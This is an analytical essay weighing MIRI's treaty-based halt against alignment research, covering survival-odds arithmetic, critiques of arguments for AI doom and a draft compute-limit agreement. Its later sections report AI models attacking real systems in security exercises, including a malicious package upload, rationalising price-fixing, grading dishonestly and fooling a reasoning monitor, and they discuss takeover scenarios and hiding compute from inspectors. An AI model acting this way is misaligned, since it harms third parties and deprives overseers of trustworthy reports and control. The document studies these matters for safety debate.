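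MIRI is also vaguer in public about how hard alignment is. In the comments under the 2024 update, a MIRI staff member acknowledged that Yudkowsky's TED talk and TIME article present alignment as an open problem but don't go into exactly how hard he thinks it is. MIRI thus gives general audiences less detail about both the difficulty of alignment and the treaty's poor odds. Hiding only the treaty's odds would suggest a bias towards its own campaign.

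The two sets of statements differ mostly in what they leave out. These omissions still matter, because MIRI promised the "full unvarnished message" in its communications strategy, and that message includes the estimate that the campaign will probably fail. The complaint about candour therefore has some force against the book and the fundraising appeal, but less against Bourgon's interview.

### Three tests

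For a critic and a defender of MIRI to agree on how to compare the two routes, they would need to judge both by the same end point, under the same conditions and with the same burden of proof.

A consistent standard judges both routes by whether people would be alive after superintelligence arrives. It would be easy to apply that test to alignment research but ask only whether governments would sign and keep a treaty, which would count the treaty as a success before it had met the same test. A halt that worked perfectly would still leave a world with no superintelligence and no safe way to build it. Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, and their colleague Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that an agreement would be "kind of a stopgap". He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could prevent superintelligence forever, and MIRI wouldn't want to.

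An earlier end point can be defended. If a halt lasted twenty years and then ended in disaster, billions of people would have had twenty more years of life, which is worth a great deal. But that benefit is different from lasting survival, and MIRI describes its mission as making the long-term future go well.

Judging both routes under the same conditions is harder, because MIRI's best-known statements assume bad conditions for alignment and good ones for a halt. MIRI calls the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade extraordinarily low, assuming that companies keep racing much as they do now. Its statement that governments can avert catastrophe assumes that those governments have changed their minds.

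A fair comparison assumes the same level of government commitment for both routes. MIRI thinks both will very probably fail if governments stay as they are. It thinks fully committed governments could enforce a halt, which could give alignment researchers the decades they may need, but that the same governments would fail if they funded a crash research programme without a halt. With full commitment, then, the comparison favours the treaty, provided MIRI is right about the crash programme.

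MIRI looks most open to the charge of a double standard on the burden of proof. Barnett and Scher want "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe before anyone resumes building it. Scher and colleagues recommend their proposed agreement although they say it is hard to predict how well its safeguards would work. But Barnett and Scher's high standard applies to a decision to build. Bourgon said he would be worried about boarding an aeroplane with a 25% chance of crashing, and anyone who builds a superintelligence on a mistaken theory of alignment exposes everyone to that kind of risk.

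Deciding to fund research is different from deciding to build. Failed alignment research uses up money and some people's time, much as a failed campaign does, and nobody has to build anything based on it. Research and campaigning should therefore both be judged by how much another year of work would raise the chance of survival. If MIRI declined to fund research because no method is yet safe enough to use, it would be applying a standard for building to a decision about funding.

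### The exit

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment research would be a strong field whose researchers had, for years, solved the problems they set out to solve. Experts would agree that its methods work on superintelligence. There would be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a single, globally monitored project would then proceed with due caution. World leaders might add their own conditions, for instance about unemployment or the concentration of power.

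Soares and Yudkowsky want cognitively enhanced people, such as uploads, to do the alignment work. MIRI's 2024 update gives a practical argument for this that has little to do with how clever the researchers are. Officials would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI, because they would have to judge a technical theory that few people understand. They could much more easily tell whether human enhancement had worked, and its risks are far lower. Enhanced people might also deliver many of the benefits that others hope for from AI in the near term.

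This plan has at least three stages after a treaty is signed. Scientists have to develop the enhancement while the halt still holds. The enhanced researchers have to solve alignment. Then governments, whose members may not be enhanced, have to recognise the solution and make sure that AI builders use it. If each stage has an 85% chance of success, all three have only about a 61% chance of succeeding. But enhancement isn't the only possible way out of the halt. Barnett and Scher also mention other kinds of AI with better safety properties, help from future AI systems if people had strong reasons to trust them, and an international project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Unenhanced researchers might also solve alignment if they had enough decades.

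The halt may not give researchers enough time to solve alignment. In *The Problem*, MIRI says that aligning superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers. Barnett and Scher write that the halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". But Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that the agreement MIRI has in mind would work for ten or twenty years, not fifty, because people will keep finding ways to train capable AI on less hardware. If alignment takes generations and the halt lasts twenty years, ordinary researchers will run out of time, and the way out of the halt will depend on human enhancement arriving quickly.

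Some kinds of enhancement couldn't. Genetic changes to embryos would take about another twenty years to produce adult scientists. They would also violate the scientific taboo against altering the human germline (the genes that people pass on to their children). Bourgon cited that taboo in the same interview as an encouraging example of restraint. MIRI's update names uploading rather than genetic engineering, but uploading would be a formidable new technology too.

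Barnett and Scher say that deciding what to do during a long halt "can mostly be pushed to the future". They expect more political will and many more researchers once a pause has begun. That is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but it leaves the treaty route least specified at the stage that has to end in survival.

### The two routes in one sum

A short formula makes the comparison easier to check. Let *s* be the chance that governments sign an adequate agreement, *h* the chance that it holds for long enough if they do, and *e* the chance of a safe exit if it holds. Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds without a halt. The chance of survival is then

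P = *s·h·e* + (1 − *s·h*)·*a*

The first term covers worlds where the treaty is signed, holds and leads to a safe exit. The second covers worlds without a lasting halt, where people survive only if researchers solve alignment in time.

The numbers here are invented, not MIRI's, and only show how the parts fit together. If *s* = 0.10, *h* = 0.5, *e* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.02, the first term is 0.03 and the second is 0.019, so P is 0.049, or about 5%. Without any prospect of a treaty, P would be 2%.

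On these numbers, Bourgon is right to rank the treaty route as likelier to work than alignment without a halt. The treaty route has a 3% chance of working from start to finish and alignment without a halt has a 2% chance, so both are "very unlikely".

Deciding where to put the next dollar also requires comparing how much P rises when *s* or *a* rises. If campaigners raise *s* by one percentage point, P rises by *h*(*e* − *a*), which is 0.29 points, because half of the treaties collapse and some of the rest end badly. If researchers raise *a* by one point, P rises by 1 − *s·h*, which is 0.95 points, because nearly all the worlds in the example lack a lasting halt. The second figure is about 3.3 times the first, so the dollar is better spent on treaty work only if it would raise *s* by more than about 3.3 times as much as it would raise *a*.

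The table keeps *s* at 0.10 and *a* at 0.02 and changes the other two.

| *h* | *e* | Chance of survival | Gain from one more point of *s* | How many times as far effort must move *s* as *a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.9% | 0.29 points | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.2% | 0.52 points | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.44 points | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2% | 0.12 points | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.9% | 0.09 points | 10.6 |
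| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.0% | None | No multiple is enough |
| 1 | 1 | 11.8% | 0.98 points | 0.9 |

If the same effort moved *s* and *a* by the same number of points, alignment research would be the better choice in every row but the last. Treaty advocacy would be better only if the treaty were almost certain to hold and almost certain to end well.

But equal effort may not move them equally. It might be more natural to suppose that a year's work raises each chance by the same proportion, say a tenth. Then *s* goes from 0.10 to 0.11 and adds 0.29 points to P, while *a* goes from 0.02 to 0.022 and adds only 0.19, so treaty work adds more. In general, under this assumption, the campaign adds an amount proportional to *s·h*(*e* − *a*) and the research adds an amount proportional to *a*(1 − *s·h*). Both contain −*s·h·a*, which cancels, so treaty work adds more exactly when *s·h·e* is greater than *a*.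 With *s* and *a* as before, *h* times *e* has to exceed 0.2. If *h* stays at 0.5, research adds more once *e* falls below 0.4. If *e* stays at 0.6, research adds more once *h* falls below one third.

MIRI's claim that the treaty is more likely to work is enough to decide where effort should go only if effort raises the two chances by roughly the same proportion, or raises the treaty's by more. Nobody seems to have measured this. MIRI said in its 2025 appeal that it still needed to hire someone to assess which kinds of communication and argument were effective. One commenter on the version MIRI posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want their donations to do as much good as possible, asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations and hoped for concrete answers. The relative effect of effort on the two chances could also differ between organisations.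 MIRI spent many years on alignment with results that disappointed it, so its effort may raise *a* less than another group's would.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 2024 update asked MIRI how best to divide extra effort between pushing for a halt and speeding up cognitive enhancement. In the example, one more point of *e* adds only 0.05 points to P, because the chance of a lasting halt is only one in twenty. One more point of *s* adds nearly six times as much. If governments had already signed, one more point of *e* would add 0.5 points.

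A critic made a related complaint in the comments on MIRI's June newsletter (2024). The critic wrote that a pause is beneficial because people use the time for something in particular, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on the problems it thinks they will have to solve. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its main focus was on making a halt more likely and improving the world's understanding. Those priorities are sensible on the invented numbers, but less so if the halt will last only ten or twenty years, because research that takes decades has to start before anyone signs a treaty.

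The formula is crude. For example, it assumes that alignment has the same chance after a treaty collapses as it would have had without one, though the extra years might raise that chance or a secret project might lower it. Changing this assumption makes little difference. If the chance of alignment after a collapse were 5% instead of 2%, an extra point of *s* would add about 0.31 points rather than 0.29. If the chance were zero, it would add about 0.28.

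### Why a low *a* puts pressure on *e*

If *e* equals *a*, the two terms of the formula add up to *a*, whatever *s* and *h* are. Even a treaty that everyone signed and nobody broke would then postpone the danger without making long-term survival more likely. A treaty improves the odds of long-term survival only if *e* is greater than *a*.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who puts *a* near zero because alignment is hard. Somebody on the treaty route still has to solve alignment or find another way to make superintelligence safe. A pessimist therefore needs reasons for a low *a* that a halt would remove, such as lack of time or commercial pressure. Recognising a correct solution would probably be less difficult in a calmer, more experienced field, but some of the difficulty would remain. However long researchers prepare, they can't safely test their theory on a superintelligence before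 they rely on it. Barnett and Scher concede that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known problems with confidence, and that nobody can guarantee quick or predictable progress during a halt.

Enhancement is MIRI's main reason for expecting *e* to be much higher than *a*. Enhanced people would do the work, so a low opinion of what present-day researchers can manage need not apply to them. But MIRI has to show that enhancement would arrive before the halt failed, and that the enhanced people would be clever enough.

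The gap also shrinks if *a* is higher than MIRI's leaders think. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance at 10% puts *a* at about 0.9, and a halt then improves the long-term odds only if *e* is above 0.9. That could be true, because patient researchers should almost certainly solve a problem that hurried ones would probably solve. But at *a* = 0.9 nobody could call the treaty route likelier to succeed than alignment. MIRI's own estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction still allows *a* to be just under 0.1. With the invented values for the treaty, alignment would then also be ahead, by nearly 10% to 3%. Bourgon's claim that every other plan is even less likely to work holds only if *a* is lower than that or the treaty is more promising.

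MIRI could accept a low *e* and stay consistent. With *e* at 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the exit fails four times out of five but is still ten times more likely to succeed than alignment in a race. The prospect of a treaty then raises the chance of survival from 2.0% to 2.9%. But treaty work would be the better use of effort only if it raised *s* more than ten times as much as the same effort would raise *a*.

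## Why MIRI expects alignment research to fail

MIRI estimates a more than 90% chance of extinction without aggressive government action, which leaves less than 10% for timely alignment and every other way of avoiding extinction combined. The argument for this estimate in *The Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has six main premises.

| Premise | What it concerns |
| --- | --- |
| Developers grow AI systems by training and do not design them | The problem, as current methods pose it |
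| Training does not settle which goals a system ends up with | The problem, as current methods pose it |
| Safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones | The problem |
| Nobody can correct the first failure with a superintelligence | The problem |
| Researchers understand too little and have too little time to learn more | The problem (understanding) and the companies' pace (time) |
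| Companies and researchers do not approach the problem seriously | Conduct |

Tractability is how much a given amount of effort raises the chance of a solution. A company that disbands its safety team makes disaster more likely without making alignment harder. MIRI can reasonably include haste and neglect in a forecast, but only the premises about the problem itself can show that alignment is intractable.

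### Goals that training leaves open

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. *IABIED Book Review*, a survey of the arguments for and against the book, gives an example from 2022. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned identical rewards, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the researchers intended.

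Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored only traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people came to want sweet food and sex. Even after they understood what evolution had selected them for, they kept inventing calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would similarly understand what its developers wanted and still pursue other things.

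Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison with evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. (This is Matthew Barnett, not Peter Barnett of MIRI.) They point out that evolution can act only on the genome, which contains very little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts a neural network during training, acts directly on every number in the network. They think upbringing is a better comparison. If everyone around a child condemns lending money at interest, the child will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

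The philosopher Will MacAskill also objected, in a review of the book, that engineers have tools evolution lacked. Rob Bensinger, who wrote most of *The Problem*, agreed in his reply and said the analogy shows only that the link between what training rewards and what a mind ends up wanting is loose by default. The CoinRun result supports him, since the researchers had all the control that evolution lacks and still got the wrong goal. But they could have fixed it by scattering the coins during training. MIRI worries about situations that developers cannot stage in advance, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

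The critics have a stronger case on how strange the resulting goals would be. An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, among them blackmail by Claude Opus 4, flattery by ChatGPT and the antisemitic outbursts of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are familiar human vices. Collier adds that today's most capable systems learn from human writing and pick up human ways of thinking from it. S.K., a forum commenter who answered the Mechanize essay line by line, named odder behaviour, such as the fixation of several chatbots on spirals. S.K. also argued that human drives would be little comfort, given what people did under the Nazis.

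MIRI's confidence depends partly on how strange a superintelligence's goals would be. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. Someone can be confident that a ticket will lose without knowing which ticket will win. But the comparison holds only if training selects goals more or less at random. If learning from human writing makes humane goals much more likely than chance would, the odds are better than a lottery's, though nobody knows by how much.

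Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand and expected an AI's values to change drastically as it improved itself. He may have been right both times. But if he expected the same disaster from two completely different technologies, his argument can't depend much on the fact that developers grow AI rather than design it.

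The book's reviewer in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* raised a more basic objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want anything. He has since disclosed that an Anthropic experiment may count against this objection. Models graded transcripts positively about 74% of the time after reading that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would bring the punishment. If this shows that models have wants, they wanted to spare someone, which is hardly an alien desire, though it made them grade dishonestly.

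### From weak systems to strong ones

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. MIRI thinks this will stop working once an AI is strong enough to win a conflict with humanity, because nobody will be left to learn from the failure.

Collier thinks this argument depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book barely mentions and never defends. If AI improves steadily, researchers will get to study many systems that are more capable than today's but not yet able to defeat everyone. She points out that progress so far has been fast but fairly predictable.

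Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that no jump is necessary. He compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers already have spacecraft and a great deal of relevant knowledge, but they get only one attempt. Researchers would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but only about an easier task. On Harms's account, present alignment work is relevant but insufficient.

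In the comments, Collier conceded that she had exaggerated how much the book depends on runaway self-improvement. She kept her main point, that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove that current techniques must fail and show at most that they might fail. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high. She also doubted that an AI becomes able to take over the world at a particular level of intelligence. A takeover could depend on biological experiments, for instance, and biologists told her that these would take a long time however clever the planner was.

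Harms is right that a mistake can be final even when progress is smooth. But having only one attempt doesn't mean it will fail. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon on the first try, after years of testing and rehearsal. To conclude that the one attempt will almost certainly fail, MIRI also has to show that practice on weaker systems is poor preparation for it.

MIRI's best reason for expecting alignment research to fail is that an AI, unlike a rocket, may know when engineers are testing it. Bensinger imagined a ruler who feels safe because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general's loyalty while he is weak is poor evidence of what he will do once a coup would succeed. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities, but it does require the AI to have some goal that a takeover would serve, so it depends on the disputed claims about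 what training produces.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range of power between helplessness and omnipotence. Microsoft, for example, is in that range because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle stage and to misbehave there in ways that people can notice and correct. An AI system that wants more power might reveal its aims at that stage, but if it is patient it will wait until it is stronger.

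Nobody knows how gradual the change will be. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who did most to popularise the gradual view, put a 30% chance on a sudden takeoff. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost it. A commenter under MIRI's *The Problem* guessed that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely, which would lower a starting estimate of 90%, for example, to 30%.

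### Getting AI to do the work

MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, in which AI is roughly as capable as people. Researchers would align an AI slightly weaker than themselves, use huge amounts of its labour to align the next one, and repeat the process with more capable ones. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition, and says the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. But he doesn't see how anyone can be confident that, without a worldwide moratorium, all this work would make no meaningful difference.

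In Bensinger's account, which partly paraphrases a conversation with someone at MIRI, an AI too weak to be dangerous is probably too weak to solve alignment. He expected people and AIs below superhuman level to make "basically none" of the necessary progress during a race. Somewhat stronger AIs might be as stumped as the researchers, get visibly nowhere, or be confidently wrong. They might also understand that helping was against their interests and sabotage the work.

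That dilemma assumes that an AI capable of doing the research would also have dangerous ambitions. Collier isn't convinced that great technical skill has to come with superhuman long-term planning, or that either leads to power-seeking. If she is right, an AI could be a brilliant alignment researcher without being dangerous. People would still have to check its answer, which is easy when a proof or an experiment can show whether it is correct. But no experiment can show whether a superintelligence is safe short of building and running one, so AI could help much more with finding a solution than with checking it.

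### Whether any evidence could count against MIRI

Barnett and colleagues object that the book's thesis can't be tested. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever see it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly, and a chatbot could seem so for many reasons. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same argument would make a co-worker's home-made cookies weak evidence of friendliness, since the cookies might be poisoned.

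S.K. replied that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying. MIRI's theory therefore predicts the same good behaviour as rival theories do. Other defenders add that the complaint applies equally to both sides, because if MIRI and its critics both expect weak systems to behave well, that behaviour refutes neither view.

This defence is fair, but if good behaviour in today's models tells us little about superintelligence, bad behaviour can't tell us very much either. The book's appendix nevertheless uses bad behaviour as evidence. Collier made the same complaint about the whole book, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares cite facts about current AI when these help their case and turn to pure theory when they don't.

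Researchers can already test parts of the argument, including whether a model behaves in unfamiliar situations as it did in safety tests and whether its stated reasons match what drives its actions. They got some evidence on both in 2026.

### Models that attacked real systems

Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked a model to get secret information from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

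In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first largely accepted that reasoning and, as TechSpot reported, blamed a "failure of operational security". It changed its mind after its researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more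 likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added hints that the attack was not allowed, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most reruns.

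The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. The institute found no resulting harm, and the developer Mythos 5 targeted refused its malicious code, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

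Anthropic had already seen a milder failure in another of its models, Claude Fable 5. In a business evaluation, Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. So a model can answer ethical questions correctly and still act unethically, as MIRI had warned in *The Problem*.

Anthropic's findings also support MIRI's worry about unfamiliar situations. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe, because none of them combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Its researchers never found a single root cause. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

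This is weaker evidence for alien goals. The models acted recklessly, but Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond finishing the exercise, and none of them tried to hide what it had done.

The models also improved. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that extra alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, even on a test it had kept out of training. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Barnett and colleagues expect this cycle of failure and repair to keep working.

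But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems, and the fall from 80% to 30% is weaker evidence of progress than it looks.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a system's behaviour and stated reasons can both mislead, researchers would like to look inside it. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network's internal activity means. MIRI doubts that it would be enough even if it worked. The same machinery that makes an AI good at overcoming obstacles would make it dangerous, so there is no separate "badness" part to find and remove. And if developers reject every version of a system that has worrying thoughts, they may end up with one whose worrying thoughts they can't detect.

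In *The Problem*, MIRI quotes two leading interpretability researchers on how far their field has to go, though it grants that the field has made some real progress. In June 2024 Leo Gao of OpenAI said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, strongly agreed and called it ridiculous to conclude from the field's progress that people had the problem under control.

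Good interpretability tools could reveal when a model's stated reasons are false. In the Mythos 5 case, two years after those remarks, Anthropic's interpretability work only "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state. A tool that sometimes catches deception would help a lot with today's models, but it is far from a guarantee about a superintelligence.

### Time, effort and the companies

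OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that it needed scientific breakthroughs. It set up a team to look for them and disbanded it ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company had severely under-resourced it. MIRI cites this as evidence that the industry isn't serious. The episode is mostly evidence about OpenAI. We would have learned something about how hard alignment is if the company had funded the team generously for ten years and the team had found nothing.

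The field's failures so far are also weak evidence that further research would fail, if only ten to twenty people have ever formed an original approach to alignment, as the commenter on MIRI's 2024 update estimated. Suppose there had been twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. All twenty would fail about 36% of the time, yet a hundred more attempts of the same quality would have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one success. If the chance per attempt were 1%, all twenty would fail about 82% of the time, and a hundred more would produce at least one success about 63% of the time.

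These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because researchers share ideas and make the same mistakes. The calculation also assumes that somebody would recognise a success. But it shows why a short list of failures can't establish that a problem is hopeless.

MIRI's better argument is that more people and money would not help quickly, because too few experts can tell a good proposal from a plausible bad one. This is a claim about tractability in the near future, since a field can train better judges if it has a few decades.

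### How low the estimate should be

The six premises behind MIRI's figure are not independent, and the conclusion doesn't need all of them. If every AI company became conscientious tomorrow, for example, the technical argument would be just as strong. Critics often attack the figure by multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent. Six independent premises that were each 90% likely would all be true only about 53% of the time, and each would have to be about 98% likely to reach 90% overall. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

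Bensinger argued that the optimists also need several things to go right: alignment has to be manageable, there has to be enough time, and even the least careful companies have to be competent. He thought it hard to be more than 90% confident of all that, which would leave at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he wasn't arguing against one. He has a point, since a 10% chance of killing everyone is an excellent reason to stop but does not make alignment research hopeless. S.K. would likewise refuse to build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide, even if the other 80% led to utopia.

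People who take the danger seriously disagree enormously about its size. Leike said in 2023 that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably between 10% and 90%. Geoffrey Hinton has given estimates of both 10% within twenty years and more than 50%. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends Yudkowsky and Soares's book to general readers but is not persuaded of its thesis, because the book leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (Byrnes, 2026) is closer to MIRI's view. Byrnes strongly expects superintelligence to be ruthless and badly misaligned unless somebody invents breakthrough technical ideas.

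This evidence makes it reasonable to be pessimistic about alignment without a halt. Someone who accepts that training doesn't fully determine a system's goals, that tests on weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones and that companies will keep racing could put the chance of timely success at one in three, or at one in ten. To put it at one in fifty, they would also have to believe that practice on weaker systems will teach researchers almost nothing of lasting use and that AI assistants will contribute almost nothing. MIRI has arguments for both claims but very little evidence, and Anthropic's progress between one generation of models and the next is mild evidence against the first.

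"Nearly hopeless" is therefore a defensible, though very pessimistic, forecast for alignment work at today's pace and in today's companies. But it overstates the difficulty of the research problem, which MIRI expects people could solve with enough time.

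## Whether a halt could be enforced if governments agreed

To enforce an agreed halt, perhaps for decades, governments would have to find most of the world's AI chips, stop the research that makes those chips more useful, and deal with anyone who ignored the halt. MIRI's most detailed plan for doing this is its draft agreement of November 2025, though Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as guesses.

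### The terms of the draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate the monitoring. Its head could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, whose factories produce most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without formally joining, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

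The central rule limits training. The draft measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
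| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For a run that needs approval, the developer would show inspectors its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to consent in writing at the site.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and afterwards it may be too late. They propose limiting the number of operations used in training instead, because inspectors can calculate that in advance. The proposed limit is well below the largest runs of 2025. A run at the limit cost about a million dollars, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many operations for its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with far more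 operations than the limit allows.

Nobody knows how many operations it takes to build a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. It also admits that the world would be "taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ operations are too few to build one.

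To enforce the limits, states would register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but only in declared buildings with inspectors, cameras and meters. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a model but not for training a large one.

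The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards and refuse to sell them to states outside the agreement. It could also cap yearly production. It would ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

A member that suspected a secret project could request an inspection at short notice. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. As the draft stands, China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own soil. Both would run independent intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learned, so a refusal would look suspicious, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

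The coalition would start with trade sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council against a state that broke the agreement or stayed outside it. If these failed, members could sabotage the computers of the state's AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. A state could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

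### Why chips can be watched

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China has begun to build its own supply chain, but a secret one would be very hard to set up.

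Large data centres are also difficult to hide. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

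For smaller sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews, informers and police work. The draft would give states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but according to its appendix, the smallest of these are expected to take until the second year. MIRI concedes in its explanation of the thresholds that clusters of this size probably can't be reliably monitored.

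Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones because many are no longer tracked. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden site with 1,000 of them could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in twelve days. In a year, it could perform about thirty times the limit, and a site with 10,000 could perform about three hundred times the limit. Whether that would be enough to build a dangerous system depends on how good the training methods are.

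Part of MIRI's answer to the worry about secret projects is that few people have the skills to build frontier AI, and that in a world frightened enough to sign such an agreement, many of them would refuse to join an illegal project or would report it. This is a fair argument against a large project, but a site with 1,000 chips might need far fewer people, and a government that ran one could choose them carefully.

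A developer could also avoid large sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that advances in distributed training could let developers spread a frontier-scale run over scattered hardware, which regulators would need ways to detect.

### The 2023 compute cap

An earlier draft shows how much the MIRI team added. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, with safety regulation for anything above 10²¹. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later about independent inspections and an agency to enforce the treaty. Cases of suspected dangerous development would go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

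Miotti expected better algorithms to make the limit too high, and proposed that the parties meet at least once a year to review it. His treaty would ban the development of human-level AI but not the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues would also let their technical body lower the limits, but they want to restrict that research as well, because a lower limit is useless once dangerous training can be done on chips that inspectors can't find.

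### How quickly a fixed limit loses its force

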